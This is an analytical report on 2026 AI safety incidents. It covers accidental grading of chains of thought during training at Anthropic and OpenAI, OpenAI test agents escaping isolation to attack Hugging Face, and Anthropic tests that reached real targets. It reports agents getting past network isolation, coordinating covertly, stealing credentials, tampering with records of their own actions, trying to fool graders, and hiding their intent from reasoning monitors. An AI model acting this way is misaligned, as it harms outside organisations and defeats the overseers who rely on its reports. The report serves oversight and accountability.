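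Anthropic did confirm an intrusion in October 2026, but it did not involve a restricted model. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through software from other suppliers (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, says they reached meeting notes, salary details and staff conversations about advanced models.

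Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the researchers had not reached model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking some of the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and thought the problems were real. He said that managing the risks of outside software is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better.

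The website files, the reported use of Mythos and Cathedral's intrusion all involved outside suppliers. Anthropic's own software seems to have held up better. The company says Cathedral spent several days trying to break into that software directly and turned to the suppliers' tools only after failing.

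## Models' written reasoning graded by mistake at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that the software that scores their models during reinforcement learning had received the models' chains of thought, which the companies had meant to keep out of the score. Mistakes in training are harder to fix than METR's stolen key or Anthropic's open file store, because their effects can remain in the finished model.

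### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

Some of the best evidence for not grading a model's written reasoning comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). The researchers gave a reasoning model a partly written program and told it to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are small automatic checks on code, and a model can pass them by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests. A second model, the monitor, read the first model's reasoning, actions and final output. OpenAI found the monitor very good at flagging attempts to get round the tests. This mattered because the first model discovered two cheats during training that affected nearly all of its training tasks.

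A model's written reasoning exposes cheating partly because a written plan influences what the model does next. After writing that it will skip some of the tests, a model is more likely to skip them than to produce a proper fix.

OpenAI found that when it penalised a model for showing an intention to cheat in its reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent.

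Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds three times in ten and success scores 10 points, so honest work averages 3. Cheating always passes the tests and scores 10. If the developer deducts 8 points whenever the reasoning mentions the cheat, open cheating scores 2, less than honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still scores 10. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, so the penalty mainly encourages the model to cheat without mentioning it, which removes the monitor's best evidence.

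The same thing can happen without anyone choosing a penalty. A grader biased towards confident, tidy prose may give slightly lower scores to reasoning that is full of doubts or reveals a shortcut. Over very many attempts, the model may stop including either in its reasoning. The simplest precaution is to give the grader only the model's actions and final answer.

### What the two companies had said

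OpenAI published its findings on 10 March 2025 and said that monitoring the chain of thought might be "one of few tools" for overseeing far more capable models. This research result was weaker than a promise, but it gave OpenAI a clear reason not to let graders see the reasoning of the models in its own products. Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI also helped write the 2025 recommendations on monitorability by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues.

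In a changelog entry of 5 December 2025 for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic stated that it did not train on the chain of thought. Two months later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that it had "attempted to avoid any direct influences on scratchpad content" during reinforcement learning. The scratchpad is the space where the model reasons. Anthropic added that the training of models before Opus 4.5 had included features that could in principle have penalised some unwanted content in the reasoning, but that it had not used those features for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

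Outsiders cannot check statements like these by using the finished model, because checking them requires seeing what the scoring software receives.

### Anthropic's three episodes

The earliest episode involved two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They also acknowledged that some training pressure had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning.

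Anthropic had shown drafts to METR, which published its assessment as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about how its training methods might make the reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic then sped up some changes to its practices.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the nonprofit Redwood Research, attributes this episode to unclear priorities. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", and Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted.) This explanation seems right, but it makes it doubtful that the episode was an operational error, because Anthropic can hardly have failed to carry out a rule that it had not clearly adopted.

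By the time it trained Opus 4.6, Anthropic clearly aimed to avoid grading the model's reasoning, but in February 2026 it reported that a technical error had let the reasoning affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (scored attempts at a task). In all the affected episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number of these episodes came late in training. Redwood thinks that even this few episodes could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour, partly because the end of training may be especially influential.

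Anthropic disclosed a much larger fault on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose draft announcement had leaked in March. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explained that there was a technical error in some of the model's training environments, each of which consists of a task and the software that runs and scores it. The error let the scoring software read the model's chain of thought. It affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes and was confined to three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

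The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When Anthropic published its account of the small fault in Opus 4.6, it either missed this second one or did not report it.

Later estimates made the February figure look worse. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August, quotes the company's revised estimates of how many episodes with exposed reasoning it had trained on:

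- Claude Opus 4.6: 0.2%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 5.1%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 1.4%
- Claude Opus 4.8: 0.27%
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: 2.7%

These figures are lower bounds, so the 5.1% for Mythos Preview does not necessarily contradict the earlier 8%. For Opus 4.6, the new minimum is at least twenty times the February figure. Anthropic wrote that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the sources of exposure, "only to discover additional sources", so any new figure from the company is best read as covering only the faults it has found so far. The investment site Webull reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

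### Effects on the models' reasoning

One might object that the exposure was harmless because the reasoning did not affect the reward. A program that checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whether or not it also receives the model's reasoning. Software can check answers this way for many office tasks and science problems.

The objection fails for at least some of the episodes. Anthropic says the scoring software sometimes included preference models, which work much like the 2019 reward model. Signs of doubt or bad intentions in the reasoning could easily lower such a score, and Anthropic accepts that this "would have applied some supervision to chains-of-thought". Even a mechanical check could reward the model for listing guesses in its reasoning, for example if it searched the whole transcript for the correct answer. It is unclear how much of the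 8% involved preference models, so the objection might still hold for most of the exposed episodes.

Tests of the finished models give some more evidence. In SHADE-Arena, testers tell a model to complete a harmful secret task alongside an ordinary one without making a monitor suspicious. With reasoning turned on, Opus 4.5 referred to the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time. Anthropic reported 26% for Opus 4.6 and suggested two possible causes, neither of them the scoring fault. It had trained Opus 4.6 early on with reasoning written by previous Claude models, and Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers, where graders could legitimately see it.

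In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview completed the hidden task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in the SHADE-Arena results, but had no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful to how the model reached its answers.

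In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also reported a few episodes during training in which the model's internal activity suggested it was considering how a grader would score its work. In one of them, it seemed to be working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of this appeared in the written reasoning, so a monitor that relied on the chain of thought would have missed it. Nobody has shown that the scoring fault caused this behaviour.

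Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the accidents were the main problem. In Redwood's critique, he guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of other pressures in Anthropic's training, such as spillover from training on answers.

He also expects grading to affect mainly what a model writes when it doesn't need to write anything down, and to do much less to help it solve hard problems silently. If so, the chain of thought should still reveal plans too complicated for the model to carry out without working through them in writing, but it would be less useful for learning about the model's passing motives.

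### Redwood's case against Anthropic's processes

Redwood mainly criticises how Anthropic develops its models. It argues that after finding the small fault in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have reworked its procedures so that the reasoning could not reach the graders again.

The argument applies to any safety measure that depends on keeping something out of training. Developers test models with "honeypots", which are staged opportunities to misbehave. A model trained on similar scenarios may learn to recognise the test. A monitoring system may also accidentally skip a small share of a model's work, and a sufficiently capable model could exploit the gap. In each case the developer would still see reassuring results. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more common as companies delegate more of the development to AI systems, which may overlook problems they were not trained to look for. It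 thinks errors of this type could be fatal with more dangerous models.

In the April update, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient" for more capable models. It did not think the errors created significant risks at Mythos Preview's level of ability.

Redwood qualifies its criticism by noting that Anthropic's case for its models' safety did not depend much on reading their reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority. Redwood does not treat these incidents as representative of Anthropic's safety work as a whole, and thinks the company takes more care over the central parts of its safety plan. The April update supports Redwood's view, since Anthropic wrote there that it had little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate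 picture of its reasoning.

But the reasoning was still relevant to Anthropic's case. The company argued that Mythos Preview would struggle to carry out a complicated plan in secret because the necessary steps would tend to show up in its reasoning. It supported this partly with a test on mathematics problems, in which replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance. This suggests that the model was not hiding a code in its choice of words, but it does not show that the model would mention an awkward motive. The August report, as thezvi describes it, again relies on the models being bad at keeping things out of their chains of thought. Grading the reasoning could improve that ability, so the mistake matters more to the safety case than Redwood's concession suggests.

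### How many samples would have found the fault

Redwood suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that the error at Anthropic happened because many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that none of the environments passed the reasoning to a grader. Anthropic did review environments before training, but it says the purpose was to find exploitable rewards and mismatches between a task's instructions and its score. A reviewer could do both without checking whether the grader could read the reasoning.

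Redwood's proposed remedy is simple. Someone could take 100 random episodes and read the exact text that went into the scoring software. If a share *p* of all episodes is faulty, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one faulty episode is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 8% and *n* at 100, this gives 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. Setting P to 95% and solving for *n* gives the number of samples a reviewer would need for a 95% chance of including a faulty one:

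n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of episodes exposed | Where the figure comes from | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, August minimum | 94% | about 110 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August minimum | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's reported target | 10% | about 3,000 |
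| 0.01% | Opus 4.6, February upper limit | 1% | about 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers will recognise a fault when they see it. Redwood notes that for this to happen, someone must tell them that the reasoning should not be there, and a failure to do so may have contributed to the problem at Anthropic.

Redwood's criticism looks strong for Mythos Preview, because a person could have read 36 samples in an afternoon. Redwood also says that a few hours' work should have revealed the fault while it was affecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, but this is less certain. In a later post Redwood gives the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic gave it only for Mythos Preview. If the share for Opus 4.6 was near the August minimum of 0.2%, a check of 100 episodes would probably have missed the fault. No comparable figure is available for Sonnet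 4.6.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to look for this kind of fault, because the errors clustered in particular environments. Checking a few episodes from every environment would reveal a bug in a rarely used one much sooner than sampling from the whole pool. Redwood similarly proposes that reviewers concentrate on the most influential stages of training.

It also describes an automated test that could be run at scale. Software would change only the chain of thought in a finished episode, then score the episode again. If the score changed by more than the grader's normal random variation, the chain of thought must be affecting the reward. Redwood estimates that building a fairly reliable check of this general kind into Anthropic's process would take a couple of person-weeks.

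### OpenAI's disclosure in May 2026

In the same critique, Redwood applauded OpenAI "for seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. It noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, and said it had heard that some staff were working hard to protect the reasoning. OpenAI disclosed within weeks that it had made the same kind of mistake.

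OpenAI built a system to automatically detect when training graded the chain of thought, and used it to scan past training runs. The scan showed that graders for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, had received the reasoning. These graders were language models that read a transcript and produced a score, which fed into the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the faulty grader in 1.5% of the episodes. A manual check of 100 random episodes would have had about a 22% chance of including none of the affected ones, so an automated scan was a considerably better tool.

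OpenAI looked for damage in three ways and showed Redwood Research an early draft of its findings. Redwood published its response as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

It first compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access and had slightly different instructions. Any effect of the reasoning on the scores was therefore too small for this comparison to detect.

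OpenAI then tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI ran experiments to see how much grading of a model's reasoning would make the model obscure it. In all but one, more samples had their reasoning graded than in any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured still did not change substantially.

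Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer wrote that news of the grading alone would have raised concern about releasing the models, and that the evidence removed 80% of that added concern. The remaining concern was about effects too rare or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect.

Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in one in every thousand of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowered the score only in those cases. With 1.5% of episodes affected, this would happen in 1.5 of every 100,000 episodes overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The comparison of graders could easily miss such a rare effect. The model might still learn to stop mentioning a desire for power, while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed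 the same.

The amount of training matters because weak pressure can add up. Redwood assumes that the effect is roughly proportional to both the strength of the pressure and the amount of training. If the reasoning accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the variation in the reward, a million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 100 episodes in which the reward depended on nothing else. OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. Redwood guessed that it might total ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the grader was involved in 1.5% of that and the reasoning changed its score 1% of the time, up to 1.5 billion tokens of training could have put some pressure on the reasoning. Even after a reduction of this size, Redwood thought the amount of training could exceed that in almost all published research on how quickly grading damages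 monitorability.

The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of misaligned goals, or something similarly worrying. In that case, a monitor could probably still catch a harmful action as a model planned it. But OpenAI would have lost an early warning about the models' motives and might pass the problem on by training later models on these models' output.

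OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, which made the disclosure more useful. Some of its reassurances still relied on evidence it did not share. For example, staff told Redwood that the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not explain why. The reviewer found the post very reasonable for a reader who gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspected it of choosing evidence selectively. Redwood suggested reporting the average difference between graders' scores with and without access to the reasoning, relative to the normal spread of rewards.

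Redwood also warned campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. It thinks it very plausible that training on older models' output and spillover from training on answers both affect monitorability more than the small share of episodes that OpenAI graded by mistake. Redwood describes the automated scan as checking only for direct grading of the reasoning.

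## OpenAI's missed warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got past the network isolation around their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI did not intend this, but its staff had seen signs three times in the previous seven weeks that models were getting around their restrictions. Each time, the work continued or resumed within days.

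The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI ran many copies of its models on these tasks, each working alone as an "agent". About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It relied on the test environment to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from one another.

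### The warnings and the decisions

Most public knowledge of what the staff saw and did comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
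| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover of a shared software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
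| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the same service | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, confirmed the link and went public the next day |

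The May warning came while OpenAI was still training the research model. The message board had begun on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their limits, and that this had probably made them more likely to think of improvising a message board during the July tests. Stopping to investigate in May might therefore have made the model itself less likely to behave this way.

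The June decision to let the test run is harder to excuse, because the security tool worked and the responders understood much of what it had found. They knew which test was responsible, that its agents were communicating with one another, and that the agents were using a shared service to reach other parts of OpenAI's network. The test did not call for agents to do either of these things. The responders may have let it run because ExploitGym tells models to hack, so signs of hacking are normal during the test, just as heavy usage at METR looked like one of its own evaluations.

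OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July but treated the problem mainly as an infrastructure fault. Staff blocked the route the agents had used, removed shared credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents got back onto the internet by another route and started a new board. Patching one flaw would have been a reasonable response if faulty software had been the only problem, but the agents were looking for such flaws and telling one another about them.

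Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, which took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect it. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Agents had read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, before responders began stopping the tests. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn of its role in the break-in, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

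### What did not reach the people in charge

The team in May and the on-call staff in June both knew about the message board. The May team also knew about the internet access, and the June staff knew about the movement through the network. The leaders who handled the July incident knew about the takeover of the software service, but OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them. They approved a repair, or at least did not prevent the restart, without knowing the facts that would have made it look dangerous.

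That wording leaves open whether anybody tried to tell them. Perhaps nobody passed on the earlier sightings, or perhaps a message arrived and its readers did not see why it mattered. A reporting rule would fix the first problem, but the second requires people who can recognise dangerous model behaviour when they read about it. OpenAI points to both, saying that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

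OpenAI was also inconsistent about how much blame to accept. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day that they "should have".

The public learned of the warnings gradually. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" and said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. It called these findings preliminary and did not mention the warnings of May, June or early July. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, it said that the agents' activity had begun in May. The decision of 27 June became public only with the August report.

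One day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it wrote about restoring some internal access to models that can work for long periods. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes OpenAI as saying it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. This may have been literally true, because OpenAI had not switched on those safeguards for ExploitGym, but it gave readers a misleading idea of how well the company was controlling its models internally.

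### Tasks that no model had solved

The agents had a strong incentive to cheat, because some of their tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the rate for each kind of task gives

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

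so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Some of this difference may reflect time, since agents stuck on a hard task worked for longer and had more chances to find the board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more room to reason than its customers can buy, and agents with larger allowances joined the board more often.

The ExploitGym paper had estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models never solved. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scoring software accepted a correct answer however the agent had obtained it, so models may have solved some of these tasks without using the intended flaw.

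Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected a second check on whether they had used the intended flaw. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

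OpenAI could have found the problem in its own past results, which included 198 tasks that no model had solved. Deleting them all could have removed tasks that would show a new model was more dangerous. Instead, OpenAI could have asked people to check whether those tasks had a solution, or given agents credit for reporting that a task seemed broken. The designers had given the agents no good way to stop, and the agents rarely gave up.

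### What the Preparedness Framework said

The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) then in force applied to "significant agents deployed only internally" if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI promised that before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High hacking ability (the lower of the framework's two danger levels), it would have safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' wishes. Its examples, which it said were not a checklist, included limits on internet access and a second AI to monitor the agent. OpenAI also promised overlapping layers of security and on-call staff at all hours.

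It is unclear whether these rules required more safeguards for ExploitGym. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High. It could argue that a test is not a deployment and that only a few employees used the research model. But it launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, which is large by ordinary standards. The framework set no figure for what counts as large.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. Safety experts said that OpenAI had skipped the required safeguards against misalignment, and the company replied that it needed them only if a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. The framework mentions that combination when it describes the risk, but the requirement beside it has no such condition. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnson of the Midas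 Project, a watchdog group, says that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly could work alone for long periods, so OpenAI's February defence would not help it here.

Johnson and others also thought the models had reached the framework's higher level, Critical, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the research model looked "awfully like" it met the standard. Johnson conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because the framework's other test requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions on this point. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI described a later model,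 Astra, as the first it was designating Critical, so it had evidently not given the research model that rating.

Critics have a stronger argument in a less noticed passage, where OpenAI wrote that if it found "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it would check the information and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. The unauthorised internet access in May and the alert in June were both evidence of that kind. OpenAI has not described such a review after either, and the July repairs dealt with a narrower problem. This was probably an operational error, since no published evidence suggests that anyone knowingly ignored the rule.

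Leaving the tests without a monitor looks more like a choice. Before the incident, OpenAI used software to read models' chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It had a good reason to remove filters that stop a model from hacking, since they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure, but a monitor that only alerts staff does not lower a model's score. The extra computing power required may have been a factor. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a run needs.

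### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped using the research model, locked away its weights and removed ExploitGym from its list of available tests. It then announced broader changes:

- It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation.
- The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour. They must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
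- It is writing rules for which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.
- It will specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- It is building tools to find and halt evaluations anywhere in the company, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert.
- It is isolating tests behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure should not open a way out.
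- It is training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

The 30-minute rule addresses the June failure most directly. It stops a test unless staff can show that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June the tests continued because staff saw no need to stop them. The rule is close to the Andon cord that OpenAI's researchers had wanted in 2019, but it applies only to alerts classed as serious.

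OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, because agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using behaviour from this incident, so the estimate may be too favourable. A page would also have helped little if the people receiving it had made the same decision as in June.

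The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The break-in was only part of the reason. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and that it had separately judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

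Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the rewrite does not in itself break a promise. Whether it strengthens OpenAI's commitments depends on the new wording, especially whether it makes clear what counts as internal deployment.

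### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and spoke with nine researchers. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board.

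The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but went along because it might help the group, though a few refused. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it as experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

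Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. The transcripts were too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing. They did not notice it lying, but could not rule that out.

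OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its evidence dated from 7 July or later. It was limited to seven agreed questions about the models involved and how they behaved, none of which concerned staff decisions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. CrowdStrike, a security company engaged by OpenAI, helped validate key findings, but neither it nor METR has published a check of what each group of employees knew. The account of the missed warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's word, although the company had little to gain by inventing something so embarrassing.

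Critics objected to the word "independent" in the title. OpenAI chose the dates, could remove any non-public information apart from the basic scope and terms, and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it depends on companies' goodwill for future access. The investigators acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

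The investigators stood by their conclusions, however, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they noted it. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. These are good reasons to trust their findings about the agents, but they don't help in judging OpenAI's management, which the investigators had agreed not to assess.

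### What OpenAI left out

Pressure for a fuller account began within days of the first disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. When the technical report came out, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the report omitted the prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's account, which included code and evidence from its systems.

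OpenAI quoted some of the agents' messages and reasoning in the summary it published alongside the report, which partly addresses the last complaint. It published nothing comparable about its employees. Readers still do not know which team saw the message board in May, whether it reported the sighting, why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices behind those decisions.

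Some of this may become public through the courts or state investigators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

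## Security tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that reached real targets

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar incidents. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, and it later found a fourth incident. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models it was testing, mainly one of Anthropic's, had targeted real people and organisations. OpenAI's models had exploited a software flaw to get online, but the models in the Anthropic and AISI tests already had an open internet connection. AISI had provided this connection on purpose, while Anthropic had not known that its tests had one.

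### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's incidents all occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Irregular, an Israeli start-up, built the exercises. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) names OpenAI and Google among Irregular's other customers.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, which it considers safe only if the test environment is properly contained. But "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" had left the environment connected to the internet, and neither company noticed. Anthropic did not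 explain what each side had assumed.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later gave Bloomberg a simpler explanation. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that he said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day. He also mentioned time pressure. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, and nobody discovered the internet connection until July. Haste could explain why someone left a control off once, but it does less to explain why this went unnoticed for months.

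Anthropic named several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Someone could have tested every route to the internet before the exercises began. Software could have monitored the tests as they ran, and both companies could have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Testing the internet routes would have taken little effort, since a short program on the test machine that tried to load a public website would probably have revealed a direct connection within seconds.

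The prompt worsened the problem because it set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The false statement about internet access also gave Claude a reason to treat anything it found as part of the exercise.

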